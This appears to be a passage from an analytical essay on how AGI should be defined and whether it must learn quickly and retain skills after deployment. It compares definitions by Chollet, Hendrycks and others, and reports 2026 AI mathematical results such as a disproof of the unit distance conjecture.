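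Chollet's formal version separates an *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces. In training, the system produces a program for the task, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to produce a better program. When training ends, the system outputs a final program, which is then tested on new situations without further help from the system. In the filing example, the employee is the system and the employee's current way of sorting documents is the skill program. Chollet warns that the test stage is only a way to measure skill at a given moment. In real life, an employee would go on learning during the test.

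The formula for a system that has to reach a set level of skill is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ prob(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Chollet measures the quantities in the fraction by program length, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Let *H* be the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. He then asks how much shorter the description of that program becomes given certain information.

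- *P*, for priors, is the share of *H* that the system's initial state already supplies. It is 0 if the system starts with nothing relevant and 1 if it starts with the whole solution.
- *E*, for experience, adds up the new and relevant information available to the system at each step of training, again as a share of *H*. Irrelevant information costs nothing, and neither does repetition of something the system has already absorbed.
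- *GD*, for generalization difficulty, is the share of *H* that would still be missing if one had both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)
- *C* is a curriculum, the particular sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and prob(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.
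- *θ* is the required level of skill, and *ω* is the value that whoever applies the measure places on reaching it. Tasks that don't matter get a value of zero.

Generalization difficulty, the least familiar of these, is high when the simplest rule that fits past examples isn't enough for future ones. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, although its program is longer.

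### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two filing systems receive the same sequence of 100 corrections, and both end up filing 95% of new documents correctly. In this invented example, the shortest adequate filing program is 100 bits long, and each system starts with 20 of those bits, which encode what a lease is. Those 20 bits and the simplest rule that fits all the corrections still leave 30 bits of the program unexplained, perhaps because the rule doesn't cover buildings with entrances on two streets.

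The fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten corrections. Each of these gives it 5 new bits and the other 90 give it none, so its experience is 50 bits. The slow learner absorbs only a little each time, so much of the same information is still new to it at the next correction. If each of the 100 corrections contains an average of 2 bits that are still new to it, its experience is 200 bits. That is more than the whole solution contains, because the measure counts the same information again each time the learner fails to absorb it.

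| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior knowledge (*P*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Generalization difficulty (*GD*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Multiplied by skill (*θ* = 0.95) | 0.41 | 0.13 |

With *ω* and the probability of success both set to 1, the fast learner scores about three times as high as the slow learner. On a test of skill, they would have scored the same. The slow learner needed ten times as many corrections, but the ratio is smaller than ten to one because the formula counts information instead of corrections and adds the same prior knowledge to both totals.

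Suppose a third system already knows the firm's rules when it is deployed. Its initial state contains the whole solution, so *P* is 1, *GD* is 0 and its score on this task is 0. Chollet intends this result, because the system has no opportunity to turn experience into skill on this task. But a supplier who improves a product by building in more knowledge can therefore lower its measured intelligence.

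"Efficient" here means needing little information, so a system that learns from few examples could still take a month to process them. Chollet mentions that others might add efficiency in time, computation and energy, as well as avoiding risk while learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses his definition, including what he means by efficiency, in the form of a dialogue. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to skill acquisition, but finds it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence. That position is reasonable, and it would justify testing AGI candidates for efficient learning without treating a high score as all there is to AGI.

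### What the formula leaves to the examiner

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score for a real system, because it relies on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, and he describes measuring prior knowledge completely as "generally impractical". His practical advice is to compare only systems with similar prior knowledge, fix a level of skill that all of them can reach, and see which gets there with the least experience. He built a set of grid puzzles on these principles, and today's ARC-AGI tests developed from it. The puzzles assume only knowledge that he thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and how to count small numbers of things.

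Chollet says that developers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive prior knowledge than the test assumes, and a large language model certainly has more. An examiner could look for tasks that the model's training doesn't help with, but could never be sure of having found any.

Chollet's definition also leaves unclear which part of an AI company's technology the score describes. He gives the example of a program that trains neural networks to play games. The training program is the intelligent system, while the finished network is only a skill program, no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. By analogy, OpenAI's training process would be the intelligent system and GPT-6 Astra its product. But Astra can also learn a filing rule in its context window, so one could treat the model and its harness as a system that produces a new skill. The definition can measure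 learning at either stage. To measure learning *after deployment*, one has to specify that the system under test is the one the customer receives, and that everything it learned in training counts as prior knowledge.

Chollet doesn't set a threshold for AGI either. He regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, relative to a range of tasks, and objects to Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. People are good at problems like those they evolved to solve. For example, they can find close to the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but do much worse at finding the longest. So he recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people. On this approach, a human-level AGI could learn the same range of things as a person from about the same amount of experience.

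### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the word "general" should be dropped because human intelligence is specialized. They would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They say a system should be judged by how long it takes to learn a new task and how many kinds of task it can learn.

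The paper that proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence sorts earlier definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks as soon as it is deployed or learn to do them, and by which tasks count (any task, any important task, any task people can do, or any important task people can do). These two choices are independent. OpenAI's Charter requires a system to do a limited range of economically valuable work, while Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires it to learn tasks from a range that extends beyond human abilities.

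Goldfeder and colleagues then reject most of the existing definitions because each is infeasible, inconsistent or not assessable. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also say it emphasizes ability over adaptability, which is hard to accept because its agent has to learn which environment it is in. They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent because he calls human intelligence "general" while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense. This objection applies only to his use of the word "general" and does not affect his account of efficient learning.

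Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that people aren't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two say their opponents confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Musk and Hassabis argue that people may not be good at everything, but a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no person ever has enough time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history and whom ordinary chess programs beat easily.

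Both sides can be right, since one means what a brain could do with unlimited resources and the other means what it can do in a lifetime. Hassabis's argument is more interesting for the definition of AGI because it defends human generality by appealing to the ability to learn. Elsewhere, in a statement Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which defines it by breadth of skill. His defence also sets no limit on how long the learning may take. A slow learner with a thousand years of practice could be general in his sense but would do poorly on the measure Goldfeder and colleagues prefer.

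Some argue that learning-based definitions have a clear measure of progress, the speed of adaptation, while definitions based on what a system can already do need an endlessly growing list of tests. This overstates the advantage, because measuring how fast a system adapts also requires choosing the new tasks, deciding what level of skill is enough and allowing for what the system already knew. Learning "anything important" is no easier to turn into a list of tests than doing "most economically valuable work".

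*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a book published independently in May 2026, measures a system's adaptability by how little people have to adjust it. The adjustments are to hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose rather than ones the system learns from data. They include the number of layers in a network and the size of each change to its weights. Boris Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices. Under the book's definition, a system has Artificial Adaptive Intelligence to the extent that it needs no such settings from people while still performing competitively across a diverse range of tasks.

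Kriuk places this between narrow and general intelligence rather than offering it as a definition of AGI. He says that no system with zero hyperparameters exists yet, and expects a general system to go further by forming its own goals. He counts choosing a prompt template, or deciding which documents to retrieve for a model, as setting a hyperparameter. By that standard, if a filing assistant works only because an employee keeps rewriting its instructions, the employee is doing much of the adapting. Counting examples would miss the employee's contribution. But developers could remove a setting by fixing its value permanently, which wouldn't make the system more adaptive, so the proposal depends mostly on its requirement that a system perform well on diverse tasks.

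### Speed, retention and deployment

Speed is central only for Chollet and for Goldfeder and colleagues. Chollet measures it in information, while Goldfeder and colleagues refer to the time taken to learn a task. None of the definitions sets a minimum time for which a system must retain a new skill. None explicitly requires the learning to happen after deployment, although several require a system to cope with things its developers didn't foresee.

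| Account | Speed | Retention | Learning after deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | Affects the score, by an amount that depends on the environment | Only where rewards depend on it | In effect, if the agent is the deployed system |
| Wang | No set rate | No stated period | Implied by insufficient knowledge |
| Xu | No set rate | Performance must tend to improve, but some forgetting is unavoidable | Implied by the open environment |
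| Chollet | Yes, as economy with information | No | Only if the system under test is the deployed one |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes, as time to learn a new task | Not in the definition | Suggested by the contrast with doing tasks on arrival |
| Kriuk | No | No | No |

A system that retains what it learns only until the session ends could do very well on Chollet's formula. For simplicity, he has the system begin every task with only its built-in knowledge, so forgetting what it learned on one task doesn't lower its score on the next. He says the formula could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime, but anyone who wants to require retention now has to add it. Xu's definition would need a requirement for speed, because his adaptive computer could take three hundred thousand corrections to learn something and still qualify.

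## How a system that does not adapt could meet a broad definition

Suppose a firm can choose between three systems for its filing room. Each can already do nearly everything a well-educated adult can do at a desk, including filing by all the usual methods. But this firm files contracts by expiry year and leases by street, and the systems differ in how they respond when a colleague starts correcting them.

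- The fixed-skill system goes on filing by signing date, however often the colleague corrects it.
- The session-only learner files correctly after three corrections, but on Monday it needs the same three again.
- The slow learner keeps what it learns permanently, but needs three hundred corrections where a person needs three.

All three are idealizations, although a language model with frozen weights and no saved notes comes close to the session-only learner. The table lists a verdict for each, assuming the system has every skill possible without the kind of learning it lacks.

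| Definition | Fixed-skill system | Session-only learner | Slow learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter | Passes if its skills cover most valuable work | Passes, unless repeated explanations make it too dependent on people | Passes if its skills cover most valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues, with learning as one task among many | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Morris and colleagues, with learning compulsory | Fails | Passes if learning within a session is enough | Passes unless the examiner counts corrections |
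| Hendrycks and colleagues, at 100% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, with the pass mark lowered to 85% | Can just pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Burnell and colleagues, with no faculty below the human level | Fails on learning and memory | Fails on memory | Fails on learning |
| Legg and Hutter (no pass mark) | Low score | Good score where one session covers the whole task | Depends on when the rewards come |
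| Wang | Fails | Passes within a session | Passes |
| Xu | Fails | Passes if the context window counts as internal state | Passes |
| Chollet (no pass mark) | Zero | Can score high | Low score |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Fails | Can do well, since the definition doesn't mention retention | Does badly, since learning takes it so long |

The fixed-skill system meets a definition only if that definition counts skills and tolerates some gaps. On Chollet's measure, it scores zero even on tasks that are new to it, because it never reaches the required level no matter how much experience it gets.

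### The ceilings on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale

Of these definitions, only the one by Hendrycks and colleagues assigns points to each ability, so we can calculate from it how much a system loses by not learning. They tell examiners to run every test of long-term storage in a new session and to disable external tools such as internet search. In most of their examples, the system sees something once, such as a phone number, a limerick or a 3,000-word story, and answers questions about it after "48 hours' worth of experiences". A system that learns only within a session has lost the material by then. It gets none of the 10 points for long-term storage, so it can score at most 90%.

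The fixed-skill system loses those 10 points too. It loses another 4 points for induction and 1 for adaptation, because both tests require finding an unfamiliar rule. Its maximum score is therefore 100 − 10 − 4 − 1 = 85%.

Even 85% may be too high. Induction and adaptation are part of on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that people can't solve with learned habits and scripts alone. On a strict reading, a system with only prepared skills would also lose the other 5 points for reasoning, which would leave 80%. Some working-memory items also resemble very short lessons. In one, the examiner shows a few pictures, each paired with a word, and then asks which picture went with "dog". If the system can't learn those pairs, it loses another point. If all of working memory requires adaptation, it loses 10 points instead of 1, and its ceiling drops to 70%.

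All these figures assume full marks on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe mental abilities as deeply interdependent, so a real system that stored nothing would probably lose points on other abilities too.

The slow learner does no better, although it is the only one of the three that retains anything. It can't remember a phone number after seeing it once, so it earns almost no points for storage. It might earn the single point for applying a user's preferences, since a patient user could convey them through repeated corrections. It would also make too many errors on the card-sorting test. It could score at most 85% to 90%, depending mostly on how well it handles induction.

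All three systems therefore fail the definition, which requires 100%, and would pass only if a high total were enough. The session-only learner, even at its highest possible score, has the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. They also compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, the lowest of the ten scores summarizes a system better than their sum does. The lowest score is at or near zero for all three systems.

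### When the tasks change

These scores describe a system on the day of the test. To see what happens later, take an invented example in which a fixed-skill system can do 95% of the tasks on a firm's list when it arrives. Each month 2% of the tasks on the list, picked at random, change so much that the old method stops working, and the system fails every changed task. After *t* months, the share of tasks it can do is:

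*S*(*t*) = 0.95 × 0.98^*t*

| Months since deployment | Share of tasks the system can do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 89.4% |
| 12 | 74.5% |
| 24 | 58.5% |

If the supplier replaces the system every three months with a model retrained on the current tasks, the share returns to 95% each time and never falls below about 89%. The firm would see a product that roughly keeps up with its work, although no model in the series ever learns anything after deployment. (Whether the supplier's retraining should count as adaptation is a separate question.)

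The model makes several strong assumptions. It counts all tasks equally and assumes they change independently, whereas in practice a new law might change a hundred tasks at once. It also treats a changed task as a complete failure, although old methods often still partly work. The rate of change is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If 0.5% of tasks change each month, a system that is not replaced could still do 89% of the tasks after a year, but at 10% a month it could do only 27%.

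The retraining figure also assumes that each new model is up to date when it arrives. If its knowledge were already four months old, as GPT-6 Astra's was, each replacement in the example would be able to do 87.6% of the tasks when it arrived and 82.5% by the time the next one came.

How long the system would count as AGI without being replaced depends on the pass mark. If the definition requires 90% of tasks, the system stops qualifying within three months. If it requires "most" tasks, the system still qualifies after 31 months. If the examiner keeps using the original task list and counts the old methods as correct, the system scores 95% indefinitely. Forecasters who don't specify which version of the tasks to use could therefore reach opposite answers about the same system.

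The session-only learner can do a changed task once someone explains the change. But after a year, more than a fifth of the tasks have changed, and someone has to explain each change again in every session where the task comes up. Such a system might do very well on a test where the examiner supplies the instructions but still be exhausting to work with.

The slow learner's result depends on how much practice it gets. If each task comes up ten times a month and each attempt brings one correction, three hundred corrections take 30 months. The chance that a task goes that long without changing again is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The slow learner's share would therefore fall as fast as the fixed-skill system's for the first 30 months, then level off at about 52%. A person who needed three corrections would master each change in about nine days.

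### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of competence without learning. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types in a conversation. Suppose programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and store in a machine those in which one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

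The machine would pass an hour-long test, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it types. If designers instead gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, Block thinks the intelligence it showed would be its own.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block assumes there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present his machine as a knockdown objection to the test.

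Block's machine behaves like a learner, although its unchanging table makes it look like a perfect fixed-skill system. It chooses each reply by looking up the whole conversation so far. If the judge corrects three filing mistakes, the machine finds a stored conversation with the same three corrections, in which the sensible party then gets the fourth document right. This would work even for a rule that the firm adopted long after the table was finished, because the programmers covered everything that anyone could type. From the outside, the machine is therefore a session-only learner. Block says that the one-hour limit isn't essential, so a machine with a table of month-long conversations would appear to have retention as well.

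Block's argument gives less support to a learning requirement than it might seem to, because a table large enough to pass for a person would also pass any typed test of learning that fits within the table's time limit. An examiner could exclude it only by looking inside, and Block himself concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Someone who accepts Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities instead of processes would not look inside, and Legg and Hutter are willing to call a giant table intelligent. Block does link what the machine lacks to abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but only with a "perhaps".

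The machine also doesn't show that anyone could build a broadly skilled system that doesn't learn. It manages without learning only because its table stores a response to every possible lesson. Such a table would be impossibly large, which suggests that learning is a much more efficient way for any real system to deal with the unforeseen.

The machine has one weakness that a real fixed-skill system would share. If the judge asks about recent events without describing them, the machine can't answer as a well-informed person would. Block replies that an intelligent person, like Robinson Crusoe, might also know nothing of the last 25 years, or that the programmers could update the machine periodically. A firm with a fixed-skill filing system could likewise accept out-of-date answers or wait for the next model.

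### How much novelty ordinary work contains

The fixed-skill system would need nearly all human skills but have no ability to learn, and it isn't obvious that such a system could be built. Ordinary work is full of things the worker has never seen before. Some of this novelty requires no learning. A calculator adds numbers that nobody has added before, using a method that never changes, and a fixed-skill system that already files leases by street could file one for a street built last month.

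The case is different when the new material is a method. "From now on, file leases by street" is an instruction, and a system that can follow it for the rest of the session has learned the rule, at least for that session. A system that can't follow it lacks an ordinary human skill that nearly every office job involves. Playing an unfamiliar board game from its rule sheet and helping a child who keeps making a particular mistake also require learning within a session. Giving the fixed-skill system more human skills therefore gives it more ways to learn within a session.

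The example is easier to imagine if the system can follow an explicit instruction but can't work out a rule from corrections. Such a system could still do a great deal of office work, but it would have some ability to learn. The slow learner needs a similar adjustment, since someone who needed an instruction three hundred times before following it would be nearly useless in an office. A more believable slow learner would follow today's instruction immediately and need the repetition only to make the change permanent.

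The session-only learner needs no such repair. It can have any skill that people exercise within a single session, and a long context window allows a long session. It can't do work that builds on earlier sessions. How much human work is like that is an open question, but a broad definition that requires only "most" tasks could leave such work out. The session-only learner is therefore a much more serious test of a broad-skill definition than the fixed-skill system.

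The fixed-skill system's chances of meeting a definition also depend on whether the definition uses a finite list of tasks or an open-ended range. Marcus and Brundage proposed ten tasks, and developers can prepare a system for every item on a finite list like theirs. The system then has to learn after deployment only if one of the tasks requires it. An open-ended range, such as every cognitive task that people can do, includes taking over an unfamiliar filing room and running it correctly within days. Developers can't prepare a system separately for every filing room in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is closer to the open-ended kind, because they say that solving all their examples doesn't prove that a system has solved the task.

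A system that can't learn after deployment may still pass an open-ended test. Suppose an examiner draws 100 tasks at random from everything people do at desks, and the developers have prepared the system for 90% of that work. It will get about 90 of the tasks right, which counts as "most" of them, and its ten or so failures will look like the gaps in knowledge that any person has. To find out whether they are, the examiner would have to teach the system those tasks and test it again on new examples of each.

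## Reasons to require rapid learning

Someone who watched the fixed-skill system fail to learn from its hundredth correction might say that it had never really known how to file. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) takes roughly this view of all skills in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post that first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence".

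### A skill includes the ability to adjust it

Bouchard's example is MaNa, a professional player of the video game StarCraft II. People who say that he can play the game expect him to cope if an opponent tries a strategy that nobody has seen before. He might lose the first few games, but he would then work out a response. The argument is:

1. Having a skill, in the everyday sense, includes being able to adjust it when conditions change.
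2. In nearly every human occupation conditions keep changing, often with little evidence to learn from.
3. A generally intelligent system has a wide range of human skills.
4. Therefore, a generally intelligent system can adjust a wide range of skills from little evidence.

The first premise supports requiring plasticity. The second also supports requiring sample efficiency, because a player who needs ten thousand games to learn to counter a new strategy will still be losing when opponents move on to another. Retention matters only over a longer period. Bouchard thinks a person might lose a best-of-five match to DeepMind's AlphaStar but would win a best-of-100 match spread over a month, which requires remembering how AlphaStar plays.

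The first premise is too strong to describe how people talk. If a brain injury leaves a pianist unable to learn new pieces, people will still say that she can play the piano. Much adjustment also requires no learning, as when a driver slows down on ice. Bouchard could make the weaker claim that some skills, such as teaching and negotiating, consist largely of adjusting to the other person. That is much harder to deny, but a broad-skill definition could accommodate it without a separate learning requirement if the examiner changed the conditions partway through the test.

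Bouchard also claims that current systems learn far more slowly than people and generalize poorly, that more data and computing power won't fix either problem, and that AGI before 2033 is therefore extremely unlikely. These are empirical claims, and they could be false even if the thesis about what general intelligence is were true, or true even if it were false.

### The claim about novel ideas

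One of the empirical claims is now outdated. In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that there was "not one example" of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Bouchard used this to argue that models have mastered little beyond what their training data contains.

A clear counterexample came six months later. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could give more than *n*^(1 + *o*(1)) pairs, where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, its construction gives at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive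 number. The company describes it as a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace much of the proof's method to earlier work but also identify a new ingredient. Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple number field, a system of numbers that extends the ordinary fractions, while the model used an infinite sequence of ever larger fields. One of the nine, Arul Shankar, concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, though people substantially improved on it within weeks.

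*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released further results in October, on 372 open problems. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The results called for some caution because OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

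In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Two Lean organizations certified both the formal statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. (The same article says that no outsider had reported checking the statement, but the certificate covers it.)

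Bouchard's claim about novel ideas is therefore no longer true, at least in mathematics. The case for including rapid learning in the definition still stands, because someone can have an original idea and still be unable to learn from a correction. But the results cast doubt on Bouchard's further claim that a system that can't adapt from little data can't do research as people do. Either some first-rate research needs less adaptation than Bouchard thinks, or the models can adapt enough while working on a problem.

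There is some evidence for each possibility. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof in one shot, so nobody corrected it along the way. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem for 15 rounds without internet access. The harness carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, and its draft independently reached the same central approach. That system changed direction because of its own failures, but it relied on saved notes to do so. Whether either system would do better on its *next* problem after working on this one is a separate question, and testing this would provide more evidence about retention.

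Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to ability in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Bouchard's second argument is that a general intelligence must learn from few examples because it must cover the full range of human skills, and some of those skills leave very few examples for a machine to study. Mathematics has an enormous written literature, and software can check many of the answers. But therapists keep their sessions confidential, executives negotiate big deals in private, and an obscure factory tool may not appear in a single online video. According to Bouchard, a machine could never acquire such skills if it needed vastly more examples than a person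 does.

Bouchard points out that professors of clinical psychology face a similar shortage, because showing students a recording of a real patient raises ethical concerns. Their students still become therapists. If a student needed to observe 50 sessions and a machine needed a thousand times as many, the machine's developers would have to find 50,000 sessions that patients had agreed to share.

This argument supports requiring sample efficiency, but it does not show that the learning must happen after deployment. A developer with permission to use 50 recordings could train an efficient learner on them and freeze its weights before release. The system would have the skill even if it could not learn any others.

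The third premise is also doubtful, because the examples needn't be of the skill itself. A psychology student starts with twenty years' experience of talking to people, and a language model has already been trained on textbooks, memoirs and many conversations in novels, so the model might need far fewer than 50,000 sessions. The unit distance proof used deep number theory to solve a problem in geometry, which shows that a model can apply knowledge from one field to a distant one, at least within mathematics.

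Developers can also collect the missing data. Trenton Bricken, then a researcher at Anthropic, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that data on office work is easy enough to collect for those jobs to be automated within five years, even if AI progress otherwise stalled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the podcast's website that a company can train a model once, on much more data than any person ever sees, and then copy it to every customer. A slow learner could acquire many skills this way. This approach would work less well for secret negotiations, where the people who have the data don't want to share it.

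Even if all three premises are true, they may not justify adding a learning requirement to the definition. If only fast learners can become good therapists and negotiators, a broad-skill definition that includes therapy and negotiation will already exclude slow learners. If a slow learner does acquire those skills, the requirement would exclude it because of how it was trained. The argument is better as a prediction of what developers will need to build AGI than as a reason to change the definition.

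### Learning on the job

Some examples don't exist anywhere until the system starts work. No amount of data collection in advance would have revealed that a particular firm was about to change how it files leases. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made this kind of learning the centre of an essay in June 2025. His argument can be put as follows:

1. An AGI could do the jobs that people do, as well as the separate tasks that make them up.
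2. People are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements.
3. Developers can't supply these improvements in advance, because they depend on the particular employer.
4. Therefore, an AGI must learn on the job and keep what it learns.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors started with no special training in his preferences but became extremely good by noticing what worked. Within a session, when he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, the model could make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended.

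Saved notes didn't solve the problem for Patel. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the session summary left out the reason for the change. *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. Even a complete archive of Patel's corrections would not by itself make a model a better editor.

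Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argues that it isn't worth building a new training process for each small task in a job. A biologist told him at a dinner that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agrees that it would be possible, but says the lab would need one training process for the way it prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

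Suppose a training process costs $20,000 to build and saves a lab $2 a slide. The lab would recover the cost after 10,000 slides. At 50 slides a week, that would take almost four years, and the lab would have to start again if it changed its stain. If it costs $50 to show a new technician what to look for, and the technician saves the same $2 a slide, the lab would recover the cost after 25 slides.

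Patel's argument is the only one here that supports all three properties. The editors show plasticity when they change how they work, and they must retain the change to be useful next month. The macrophage example adds sample efficiency, since a system that needed thousands of labelled slides for every small task would cost too much to teach. As a practical standard, Patel suggests in the June essay that after six months an AI video editor should understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

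The second premise is the most open to challenge. Greenblatt says in his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that something other than on-the-job learning limited AI at most useful tasks. The systems of mid-2025 were worse at programming than people who had only three hours, which is too little time to learn much about an employer. He also thinks a modest amount of extra training would have solved Patel's particular problems, if someone had offered it as a convenient product. Patel's experience with his podcast is therefore good evidence that learning matters in some jobs, but poor evidence of how many. That number matters for a definition like OpenAI's, which requires only "most" economically valuable work.

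Patel himself considers another objection, that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company. The objection has little force for company-specific skills, because they are useless to other customers.

### A human being is not an AGI

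Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, went further in a November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that "a human being is not an AGI". He said that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows rather little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

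His position differs slightly from a demand that AGI be able to learn. He takes "AGI" to mean a system that can do everything on arrival, and concludes that the term led researchers towards the wrong goal. Someone who is certain that people are generally intelligent can start from the same facts and reach a different conclusion:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. No person arrives with the skills for most jobs, but people can learn a great many of them.
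3. Therefore, general intelligence lies in the ability to learn skills, not in already having them.

This argument works better against some definitions than others. A single person would fail the Charter's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and that of Morris and colleagues, which requires matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, compare a system with one well-educated adult, who passes more or less by design. Their definition can count people as generally intelligent because of abilities they already have, although one of those abilities is storing new memories.

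One could also deny that a machine must be general in the same way as a person. An encyclopedia covers more subjects than any scholar, and people call it a *general* encyclopedia even though it can't learn. Supporters of the requirement would have to reply that "general" modifies "intelligence" here, and that intelligence involves learning. But that reply relies again on Xu's axiom, which someone who defines intelligence by skills has no reason to accept.

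The teenager in Sutskever's example needs plasticity to begin a profession and retention to practise it. On sample efficiency, Sutskever notes in the interview that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But a slower learner with the same range could eventually learn every job, so the argument from human generality doesn't by itself set a minimum learning speed.

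### Developers can buy skill

A weaker version of Chollet's argument leaves out his formula and treats skill only as evidence of generality. If generality means coping with tasks that nobody prepared the system for, and developers can raise a system's score on any known task by training it for that task, then a high score on known tasks is weak evidence of generality. An examiner would learn more by watching the system acquire a skill it hasn't practised.

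Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can cope with unprepared tasks. A system with that ability passes the examiner's test 90% of the time. Without it, a system that has had no special preparation passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system has the ability rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

Now suppose the developers trained the system for this kind of test, so that it would pass 80% of the time even without the ability. The same pass then raises the probability that the system has the ability to only 22%, barely above the examiner's initial estimate.

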